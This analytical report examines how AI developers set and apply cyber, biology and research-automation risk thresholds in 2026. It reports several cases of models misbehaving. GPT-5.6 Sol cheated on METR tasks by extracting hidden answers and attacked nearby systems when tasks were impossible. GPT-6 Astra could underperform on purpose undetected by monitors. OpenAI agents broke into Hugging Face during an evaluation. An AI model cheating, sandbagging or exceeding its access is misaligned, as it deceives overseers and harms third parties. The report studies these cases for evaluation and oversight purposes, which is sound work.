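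Claude Mythos Preview in April and GPT-5.5 in May each finished 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for each model's true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so identical scores don't show that the models are equally good. One might succeed 15% of the time and the other 50%, and each would still have a better than one in ten chance of scoring exactly 3. Even if GPT-5.5 had finished 8 attempts, the difference from 3 would not have been statistically significant.

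A developer's verdict on "3 of 10" would depend on its threshold. If the threshold is finishing the attack at least once, both models meet it. If it is finishing at least half of the attempts, both fall short, but the interval includes 50%, so a cautious developer couldn't rule out a true success rate that high. If it is succeeding 80% of the time, the result is good evidence that neither model reaches it.

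Which of these rules makes sense depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If an attacker can try again unnoticed, a 30% success rate per attempt gives a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Even if the true rate is only 7%, the chance is still about even. If the first failure alerts the defenders, the success rate for a single attempt is the one that matters.

### One score and two release decisions

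According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the Institute's end-to-end attack simulations. The Institute took this as a sign that recent progress in cyber capability extended beyond one family of models.

Anthropic had stressed the unusual cyber risk of Mythos Preview and at first limited it to partners in critical industries. Its policy no longer had a cyber threshold, so it made this release decision without a capability verdict. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that the company had assessed its models up to then at High rather than Critical. Models rated High can be released once strong safeguards are in place, and OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available.

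The developer without a threshold was therefore the more restrictive of the two. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*, which relies on reporting by Ars Technica, suggests that Mythos may have been less a singular leap than a sign of broader progress. That is a fair reading, but the same scores could also be a reason for OpenAI to have been more careful with GPT-5.5. The test can't be used to choose between these readings because it doesn't measure what either release would lead to.

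The two cases also differed in ways the score doesn't measure. Working through a known type of network attack is a different skill from finding unknown flaws in widely used software, and two models could match on one and differ on the other. The score also doesn't reflect how well each developer's refusals and filters would have stopped a member of the public from using the capability.

The order of release might matter too. A developer that counted marginal risk could argue that GPT-5.5 added little, since Mythos Preview had already done the same thing. But most attackers couldn't use Mythos Preview, so a model on general sale might still have changed what was available to them. Google DeepMind's baseline avoids this problem because it is a world without generative AI, where neither model exists.

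### GPT-5.3-Codex and the clause on autonomy

Three months before the GPT-5.5 result, a cyber verdict had already caused a dispute, though not about any test. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High in cyber security as a precaution, the first model to be treated this way. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors AI companies, did not dispute the classification. It argued that the classification required further safeguards against the model acting in ways OpenAI did not intend, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

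OpenAI replied that its framework calls for those safeguards only when a model also has long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a whole cyber attack, without human direction.

Three passages in the Preparedness Framework bear on this.

- The list of safeguards for High cyber capability includes protection "against misalignment" for large-scale use inside the company. It does not mention autonomy.
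- The neighbouring column, which describes the risk, does mention it. "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could get round OpenAI's monitoring and isolation might undermine the company's control of every other risk.
- A separate table has an entry for long-range autonomy. The response listed there is to require a report on misalignment safeguards "if a model has High or Critical capabilities" in any tracked category.

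Read literally, the first passage favours the Midas Project, because it requires the safeguards once a model is rated High and OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. OpenAI's reading better explains what the safeguards are for, since the framework connects the danger they address to models that can act alone for a long time. The third passage can support either side. It appears under the heading of autonomy, so OpenAI can treat autonomy as a condition, but the sentence itself mentions only High or Critical capability.

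OpenAI's position is also easier to defend for some High models than for others. A model that is High because it automates "end-to-end cyber operations" is very close to having long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, but one that is High only because it finds and exploits flaws may not be. When OpenAI treats a model as High because it can't rule the level out, it may not know which description applies. In February it made the cautious assumption about cyber capability but the less cautious one about autonomy.

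The two sides disagreed about whether the reference to autonomy in the column describing the risk limits when the safeguards in the next column are required. They could accept every score OpenAI published and still disagree, and a new test of autonomy would help only if OpenAI's reading were right. Adding "for models with long-range autonomy" to the list of safeguards would have answered the complaint, while deleting the reference to autonomy from the description of the risk would have removed most of OpenAI's defence.

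The wording matters legally because California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties. But OpenAI interprets its own framework day to day, and a committee of its board oversees the process.

The risk became concrete in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training run and internal use in which models had tools. The incident makes the clause's purpose easier to see, but it doesn't prove that the Midas Project's reading was correct or that the disputed safeguards would have stopped the agents.

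### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI based its "cannot rule out" announcement of 7 August 2026 on a few days of internal tests and expert views. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The definition of Critical was the same on both dates, so the change in verdict came from new evidence.

Part of that evidence was a public test called ExploitBench, in which a model tries to write a working exploit for each of 41 known flaws in the part of a browser that runs web pages' code. Astra scored 100%. The scoring is generous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the model gets five attempts at each flaw, and that one complete success earns full marks. A model that succeeded in half of its attempts would on average score at least 97%. By the same method, three successes in ten attempts at the Institute's network attack would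 also count as 100%.

OpenAI also thought that old flaws in Astra's training data might have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test with 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data cutoff. It reported that Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while using far less computation. During this test, Astra also found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted.

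The most direct evidence came from OpenAI's specialists, who tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. OpenAI gave no success rate for either exercise, so it is unclear how many attempts Astra needed or how many other targets it failed on.

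Threshold decisions in biology rarely rest on evidence this concrete. Testers can run an exploit to see whether it works, but experts have to guess whether a model's plan for making a pathogen would work. In the same system card, OpenAI was still treating Astra as High in biology as a precaution, based on question-and-answer tests. It kept the precautionary wording even though three of the four scores were above its indicative thresholds once it counted refusals as correct answers. In cyber security, it could drop that wording and state that the model meets the threshold.

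Working exploits are also reliable evidence even when a model can hide its abilities. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to do badly on a test and hide it, could often do so without the monitors noticing. A low score from a model like Astra is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that a dangerous capability is absent. Evidence that a model has reached a threshold doesn't have this problem, because a model can't fake an exploit that works.

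### How hardened is "hardened"?

Irregular, a security firm, tested Astra with OpenAI's cooperation. Irregular's main suite, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on real software and devices, with no planted flaws. The firm's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these results.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
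| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as a model that OpenAI had rated High. It also found zero-day vulnerabilities in a widely used database system, a browser component and a mobile device. Its average success rate on a separate set of ten long attack scenarios was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol, and it completed nine of the ten at least once.

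Irregular concluded that Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In the browser challenge, for instance, Irregular had switched off a layer of protection that an ordinary user would have, so a real attack would have needed another step. OpenAI's Critical threshold is about hardened targets, and if "hardened" means what Irregular means by "fully hardened", Irregular's results do not support a Critical verdict.

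OpenAI's specialists reported that Astra did take that kind of step against their hardened browser. The two accounts can both be true if the targets differed, or if OpenAI gave Astra more attempts or better tools. They could also differ because "hardened" has no agreed definition, and OpenAI's threshold doesn't define it.

Other words in the threshold are also open to interpretation. A Critical model must develop exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems. OpenAI described success against one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, along with the zero-days from the other tests. A strict reader could say that two is not many. A reader concerned with the threat would answer that such software runs on an enormous number of machines, and that a model that can break two such systems can probably break more. When OpenAI explained the verdict in plain words, it described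 an easier standard, "many well-protected systems", and did not mention severity levels or critical systems.

The Elite results don't settle the matter either. Irregular reports that the models solved no Elite challenges, but it doesn't say how many it set. Its difficulty ratings are predictions, and they weren't very accurate for these models. Both did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. A developer that required an Elite success would have put Astra below the threshold, while one that looked for double the score of Astra's predecessor would have put it above.

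OpenAI's verdict looks right on balance, mainly because of the browser attack, but it depends on specialists' work that outsiders can't examine in detail. The verdict also goes against the company's commercial interest, which makes it easier to believe than a reassuring one would be.

### Releasing a Critical model

The framework recommends halting development of Critical models until adequate safeguards exist, but it does not specify whether "cannot rule out" is enough to trigger that halt. In August OpenAI paused only the internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Separately, after the Hugging Face break-in, it had paused some training for two weeks, and it held back its largest training run until 28 August. Four days after restarting that run, it announced that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

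A critic could argue that OpenAI should have halted completely once a model was suspected of being Critical. OpenAI could answer that the halt applies to models that reach the level, and that it had the safeguards in place by the time it made that finding. As with GPT-5.3-Codex, the answer depends on the wording of a clause. Outsiders have little to check the answer against, because the 2025 framework left the Critical safeguards to be worked out later.

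On 3 September OpenAI released Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) called the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get it first, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged these limits would also block some legitimate work on finding and fixing flaws.

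So OpenAI gave its highest verdict to a model that the public could use within days, whereas Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview without giving it a cyber verdict. OpenAI relied on safeguards to release Astra. The model refused 91.5% of test requests designed to get past its training, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra still answered about one in twelve, but this figure doesn't account for the separate filters that OpenAI runs around the model. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop the model if it appears to be acting without authorisation. When OpenAI gave both models impossible or very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

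These measures might lower a rating based on harm, but not one based on capability, because Astra could still write the exploits. If evaluators applied Google DeepMind's wording to the public version of Astra, they would count fewer successful attackers, and therefore much less additional harm, than if they applied it to the model without safeguards. The same model could therefore be above the threshold when tested without safeguards and below it as released.

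### Changes since September

In August, OpenAI promised to extend its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI also now prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and requires stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended.

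These changes affect what OpenAI must show before it proceeds with a model, not how capable a model must be to count as High or Critical. They have already led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to a model it had rated Critical and released anyway. OpenAI lists Astra among the models that needed more time to meet its safety standards.

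## AI research automation: how scoring and reference years change the finding

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for models that automate AI research. If models did most of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, new capabilities could appear faster than a company could test or control them. Although this risk doesn't depend on a particular attacker, Anterola and colleagues add that it would make every misuse risk worse, because existing defences might not keep up.

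Some evidence on how close AI research is to being automated comes from tests that measure the length of tasks models can complete. Most of the rest comes from AI companies' records of how their researchers use models.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is how long the task would take a skilled human, so a horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 11 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against this confusion.

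In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

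The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts.

| How cheating attempts count | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the standard scoring rule, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If cheating counts as success, Sol could do nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. The upper end of the middle interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

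To find a model's horizon, METR gives it tasks of many lengths and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, showing the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An invented example shows why the scoring rule affects the horizon so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of four task lengths.

| Time a skilled human needs | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating attempts |
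|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 hours | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 64 hours | 1 | 4 | 5 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rates are 90%, 70%, 30% and 10%, and a logistic curve (the usual choice for yes-or-no results) crosses 50% at 8 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gives rates of 90%, 78%, 50% and 20%, and the curve crosses 50% at about 15 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rates are 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. These all stay above 50%, so the horizon is beyond the longest task, and extending the curve puts it at about 150 hours.

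Only ten attempts, a quarter of the total, involved cheating, but nine of them were on the two longest tasks, where cheating changes the slope of the curve most. The 150-hour figure is also a guess about tasks that weren't in the test. METR's tasks have the same limitation. Anterola and colleagues note that by May 2026 the best models could complete all but a few of them.

Each rule has some merit. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieved within the rules, but may understate its ability, since it might have completed the task honestly if it had tried. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, although finding an exploit takes some skill. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on its other attempts at tasks of that length, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. In Sol's case,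 discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

Even 11.3 hours could be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success under all three rules. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats, so rewriting the instructions could change the measured horizon even if the model stayed the same.

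### Why the verdict stayed the same

METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust, but it still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. The verdict is the same for all three figures, even though the largest is at least 24 times the smallest. In the biology trials, by contrast, a modest change to a cut-off or a control group was enough to reverse a verdict.

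The verdict still held because METR had based it on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on the time horizon. Both suggested that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. This reasoning depends on those models being well short of automating AI research, which seems right.

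The threshold is also far from anything the test measures. A model that could finish half of the seven-week programming tasks it was given might still be poor at choosing what to study or judging whether a result mattered.

If METR had applied a numerical cut-off, the verdict would have depended on the scoring rule. With a cut-off of 40 hours, Sol would be below the threshold if cheating counts as failure and above it under either of the other rules. The same problem would affect the proposal in a forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, to halt development when an independent body judges that a model's 50% time horizon has passed two months (about 340 hours of full-time work). Under METR's standard rule, Sol is far below that threshold. If METR discards the cheating attempts, the best estimate is still below it, but the interval extends far above,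 so a cautious evaluator couldn't rule out that Sol had passed it. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is "over 270 hours", which could be on either side of the threshold.

METR's verdict is probably correct, but it is less independent than it looks. METR's own measurement settled very little, so it relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI, the company whose model it was judging. OpenAI also had to review and approve METR's post. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The argument from the trend also has a weakness, because a threshold for runaway progress is meant to detect a model that breaks the trend.

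OpenAI made a stronger claim about the same model in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached even High, the level below Critical.

METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved. If OpenAI's monitoring could catch the cheating, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. A future model that appeared to cheat much less might worry METR more, since it might only have learned to hide its cheating. A model that hid its cheating would also get a higher time horizon score.

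### Three companies' thresholds

OpenAI's wording comes from its 2025 framework, which the company is rewriting. Anthropic's comes from version 3.2 of its policy (April 2026), as quoted by Anterola and colleagues. Google DeepMind's comes from version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (also April 2026).

| Developer and level | What has to happen | What people still do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
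| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Lead the research | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | A "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new generation of model in a fifth of the usual time, "sustainably for several months" | Nothing essential, since the level means "fully automated AI R&D" | Progress in 2024, for the speed test |
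| Anthropic | The company observes or expects double the rate of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automation | Not stated | The rate expected without significant help from AI |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | People have used the model to speed up AI development, and progress is "substantially accelerating" | Not stated | "Historical rates", with no years given |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI capabilities | Nothing within that team's work | The cost of the human team |

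A model that tripled the pace of progress would exceed Anthropic's threshold but not meet the speed test for OpenAI's Critical level. Google DeepMind could decide either way, because its threshold uses the word "substantially" without giving a number.

The gap between twofold and fivefold acceleration narrows if duration counts. A year at double speed produces 24 months of progress, 12 more than usual. Three months at five times the usual speed produce 15 months of progress, also 12 more than usual. Anterola and colleagues, who propose a common threshold based on the rate of progress, use this equivalence to compare the two. The equivalence holds only if OpenAI's "several months" means three, and even then the extra year of progress comes in a quarter of the time under OpenAI's version.

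*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the speed test would come too late, after about three years' worth of progress. At five times the usual speed, that much progress would take about seven months, so the objection depends on reading "several" months as fairly long. The post also doesn't address the other way to reach Critical, a superhuman research agent, which OpenAI could detect earlier. Its criticism that OpenAI never defines a "generational" improvement is stronger. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example, but people could reasonably disagree about which later releases were steps of that size.

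Anthropic's threshold is the easiest to reach early because its word "expect" lets the company act on a forecast. Google DeepMind's acceleration level is reached only after the model "has been used" and progress has sped up in response.

Whether a model reaches Google DeepMind's automation level also depends on how "any team" is read and how much the model costs to run. "Any team" could mean at least one team, perhaps one with unusually routine work, or it could mean every team. The model must also do the work at "approximately comparable" cost. At OpenAI, a researcher at the 90th percentile of use consumes more than $7,000 of tokens a day at the prices outside customers pay, or about $1.75 million over 250 working days. If replacing a team cost several times its budget, the model would stay below the level however well it did the work. The cost condition makes some sense as a forecast of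 whether a company would actually replace the team, but prices fall, and a developer in a race might be willing to overpay.

### How the reference year changes the answer

OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools of 2021, but it measures research automation against a 2024 baseline. Researchers already had chatbots and coding assistants by 2024, so that baseline includes any help those tools gave.

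Up to version 3.0, Anthropic's policy compared the rate of progress with the rate from 2018 to 2024, according to Anterola and colleagues. Version 3.2 instead compares it with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an index of AI capability rises by 18 points this year and a company's threshold is a doubling of the rate.

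| Reference | Points a year | This year's pace relative to it | Has the pace doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 2018–2024 | 8 | 2.25 times | Yes |
| 2024 alone | 12 | 1.5 times | No |
| This year without AI's help (estimate) | 15 | 1.2 times | No |

If progress was already speeding up before 2024, a baseline that includes the earlier years makes today's pace look more unusual. Much of that speed-up might have come from companies buying far more computing power and hiring more people, rather than from automation. Anthropic's current baseline tries to exclude the effects of both, and in principle it is the most sensible of the three. But it depends on estimating how fast research would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. An analyst who thinks progress would otherwise have slowed to 9 points, because the easy improvements had run out, would conclude from the same data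 that AI had doubled the pace.

A baseline that moves forward each year would be even worse. Anterola and colleagues point out that if the pace of progress rose steadily, the baseline would rise with it, so progress might never appear to break the trend, even after a very large cumulative increase.

### Claude "leads" 26% of the work, but the pace has not doubled

Anthropic has published two findings about its own research that people can quote for opposite purposes. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. That month it also found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

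The 26% is the share of work that Claude "leads", meaning that it takes the leading role while people supervise it. It doesn't mean that Claude did a quarter of Anthropic's research by itself. Anthropic notes that it used its own models for the ratings, which is a reason for some caution about the exact number.

In Anthropic's definition, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, the doubling means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale (three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently), a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, because that wouldn't necessarily double progress.

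The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a project takes 100 days and a model takes over 26 of them, finishing its part instantly. The project still takes 74 days, so the work goes 100/74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed, the model would have to take over half the work, and to reach OpenAI's fivefold figure, four-fifths. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits the overall gain.

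The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code, human code review became the constraint at Anthropic. The 80% figure does not mean that Anthropic was moving several times as fast, because writing code is only one stage of research.

The calculation doesn't rule out a doubling in August, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. If that help made the other 74 days go one and a half times as fast, the project would take about 49 days, roughly half the original time. However, supervising Claude takes time that the example ignores, experiments need computing power that Claude can't supply, and the share was presumably well below 26% for most of the six months.

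Someone who argues that AI has begun to build itself can cite the rise from under 1% to 26%, while someone who thinks the alarm is premature can cite the lack of a sustained doubling in the pace. These findings are compatible, because the pace could have risen by 50% without doubling. The lack of a doubling also doesn't by itself settle whether Anthropic's threshold has been met, because the company must also consider whether it expects one. The share's 25-point rise in six months is a good reason to keep asking that question.

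### OpenAI's automated research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. On 6 September 2026 the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal.

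OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The system OpenAI wants by 2028 would set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision, according to Fortune (2026).

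One figure in the announcement makes the claim look weaker. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human 4 to 8 hours. If failed tasks were included, the share that agents finished unaided would be even lower. The figure also doesn't directly cover tasks that take a few days. Agents probably needed more help with those, since OpenAI found that more complex tasks need more steering.

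Under OpenAI's definition, a system can need correction and still count as an intern, because an intern works "under human direction". If OpenAI had defined an intern as a system that usually completes a day's work without help, the same records would have supported the opposite verdict. Both definitions are reasonable, since human interns need help too. But they imply very different savings of researchers' time, and the public can't tell from the word "intern" which kind of system OpenAI has.

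OpenAI also reported that its research organisation now uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, whatever it produces. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reads the figure as showing how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. That reading is right, because four agents that each spent two hours trying the same fix would also count as one agent-workday.

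Other figures have similar limits. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but researchers also had much more computing power. Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge them and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what agents produced. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than these measures, though it believes agents are "meaningfully accelerating" the work.

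Meeting this goal also doesn't mean reaching OpenAI's High safety threshold, which requires more than an intern: the equivalent of a mid-career research engineer for every researcher. The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* quotes Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, as saying he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 below High, and both judgments can be right. The boundary is unclear, though, because three agents working all day beside each researcher might together be worth one good engineer, and OpenAI hasn't published a way to convert between the two.

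### Naam and Amodei on the same year

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, takes the sceptical side in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He reads models' results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. This seems to conflict with the rising success rates OpenAI reported the same month, but the two may cover different sets of tasks. Success on tasks that researchers choose to delegate can rise partly because the researchers learn which ones to delegate, which doesn't affect results on a fixed test.

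That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He can see internal evidence that Naam can't, but his company's importance depends partly on the claim being true.

Amodei and Naam disagree less about the present than their titles suggest. If AI's help made research 20% faster, Amodei would be right that models had started to improve their successors, and Naam would be right that there was no explosion. They would still have to argue about whether that gain grows with each new model or is held back by code review, computing power and human judgment. A year of higher usage figures wouldn't settle this, since usage can triple while research barely speeds up. Even if Amodei is right that the process is "starting", it need not have doubled the rate of progress, which his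 own company's threshold requires.

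## Proposals for making verdicts comparable

Developers use such different baselines and cut-offs that their verdicts would be hard to compare even if they shared all their data. Researchers have proposed remedies that range from developers publishing more about each test to a single minimum threshold for the whole industry. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have also begun to require developers to put their thresholds in writing.

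### Publishing what a reader needs

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests in which a model answers questions about chemistry or biology. The standard has 28 criteria, not all of which apply to every test. Anyone can use them to grade a developer's published report, giving one point for each criterion fully met and half a point for each partly met.

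On thresholds, the developer must at least state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous capability. For full credit, it must give the scores that would rule the capability in or out, justify them, and say whether it chose them before or after running the test. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented multiple-choice test on which science undergraduates score 60%. A score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, but a higher score is only minor evidence that it has the skill, and the developer has to test further.

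On human baselines, the developer must describe who took the test, how it recruited them, how they scored, the conditions they worked under, and how their test differed from the model's. If there is no human baseline, the developer must explain why and offer another comparison. This information must appear in the model's own report, so a baseline that appears only in the paper that introduced the test earns no credit. For instance, a developer reporting that its model beat the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test would also have to say that the experts worked without colleagues or AI models, which helps a reader interpret the result.

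Published reports have a mixed record against the standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the standard with OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all among the most detailed of that spring. Each included useful details that the other two lacked. Competitors had therefore published at least some of what each report left out, which makes it harder to argue that all the missing details were too sensitive or too much work to include.

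STREAM assesses how well a developer reports an evaluation, not how good the test is or how well the developer interprets the risk. A developer could get full marks for describing a threshold that no model could ever reach. Readers would be able to see the mistake, which is an improvement, but the developer's verdict would not change.

The first version of STREAM also applies only to benchmarks, which are sets of questions with automatic or expert grading. Ho and Berg found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and that they were the only tests whose published results outsiders could interpret clearly. STREAM therefore starts with the tests that developers already report best. McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary guidance for trials that compare people with and without access to a model, where readers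 lack the most information.

### Choosing the rule before seeing the data

A developer that reports everything can still pick its main outcome after looking at the scores. Medical researchers guard against this by registering their plans before a trial begins. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adapts the practice to trials of AI in 33 guidelines. Four are directly relevant to the disputes over verdicts.

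- Researchers should register the protocol and the analysis plan publicly before collecting data, and report every departure from them.
- They should name one primary outcome, or a combined score with weights they have justified in advance. If they have to change it later, they should report the results both ways.
- They should state beforehand how large an effect would matter in practice.
- They should try out the tasks first, to check that scores have room to rise and fall.

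These steps would have prevented some of the earlier arguments. OpenAI would have had no reason to correct for 50 comparisons in 2024 if it had named total accuracy as its primary outcome. A pilot study could have shown Anthropic that a fivefold improvement was unattainable.

The guidelines also suggest equivalence testing for researchers who expect little or no effect. These researchers would choose the largest effect they would tolerate and check whether the data exclude anything bigger, rather than test whether the effect differs from zero. By that approach, Active Site's laboratory trial roughly excluded a tripling of novices' success rate but not a doubling. This is more useful to a developer than "no significant difference" because it shows which thresholds the developer can conclude the model has not reached.

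Following the guidelines would be expensive because trials would need more participants. For a new field, the guidelines recommend planning to detect effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, with a p-value cut-off of 0.005. A trial would need roughly 170 to 300 people in each group to have 80% power. Active Site's groups had 76 and 77 people, and Amazon's had 35 to 49. The paper acknowledges that some teams will struggle to meet these requirements, and that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines produces better studies.

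The same paper prefers "treatment effect" to "uplift" as a main label, because "uplift" implies that AI improves performance. "Treatment effect" also covers cases where AI makes no difference or worsens performance. Researchers who expect improvement may design and report their studies accordingly. OpenAI in 2024 and Active Site in 2025, for instance, tested only for improvement. Active Site's result for the three core tasks was a ratio of 0.79, which is easier to describe as a treatment effect than as uplift.

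The paper's other objection is that the term "uplift study" doesn't specify the type of study. People use it for both randomised trials and simple before-and-after comparisons, which are much weaker evidence that AI caused a change. The guidelines suggest a fuller sentence that gives the population, the AI system, the outcome, the effect size with its interval, and what the comparison group had. Reporting the "4.16×" figure from the Scale AI trial this way would make most of the misunderstandings about it much less likely.

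Registration stops a developer from changing its rule to suit the data, but it doesn't make two developers choose the same rule. Amazon could register its "all criteria" rule while a competitor registers an "any criterion" rule, and both could follow their plans and still reach opposite verdicts.

### A common unit of harm

Anterola and colleagues want developers to share a minimum threshold and a way of measuring it, while leaving each free to be stricter. For misuse, they propose to compare models by the harm they would be expected to add in a year, the same quantity that testers need for Google DeepMind's cyber threshold. For each kind of attack,

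expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

An analyst takes the difference between the figures with and without AI, and adds up the differences across all kinds of attack.

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at one kind of online extortion, 5% succeed, and each success costs $200,000. Expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model is open to the public, attempts rise to 12,000 and the success rate to 10%, so expected harm is $240 million, which is $140 million more than without the model.

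The method then adjusts for how the developer releases the model. Public access counts as 1, more restricted access as less than 1, and a model that anyone can download as more than 1, because users can remove its safeguards. In an example with invented exposure figures and a $50 million cut-off, the same model gets different verdicts.

| Release | Exposure compared with public access | Harm added per year | Above the $50 million cut-off? |
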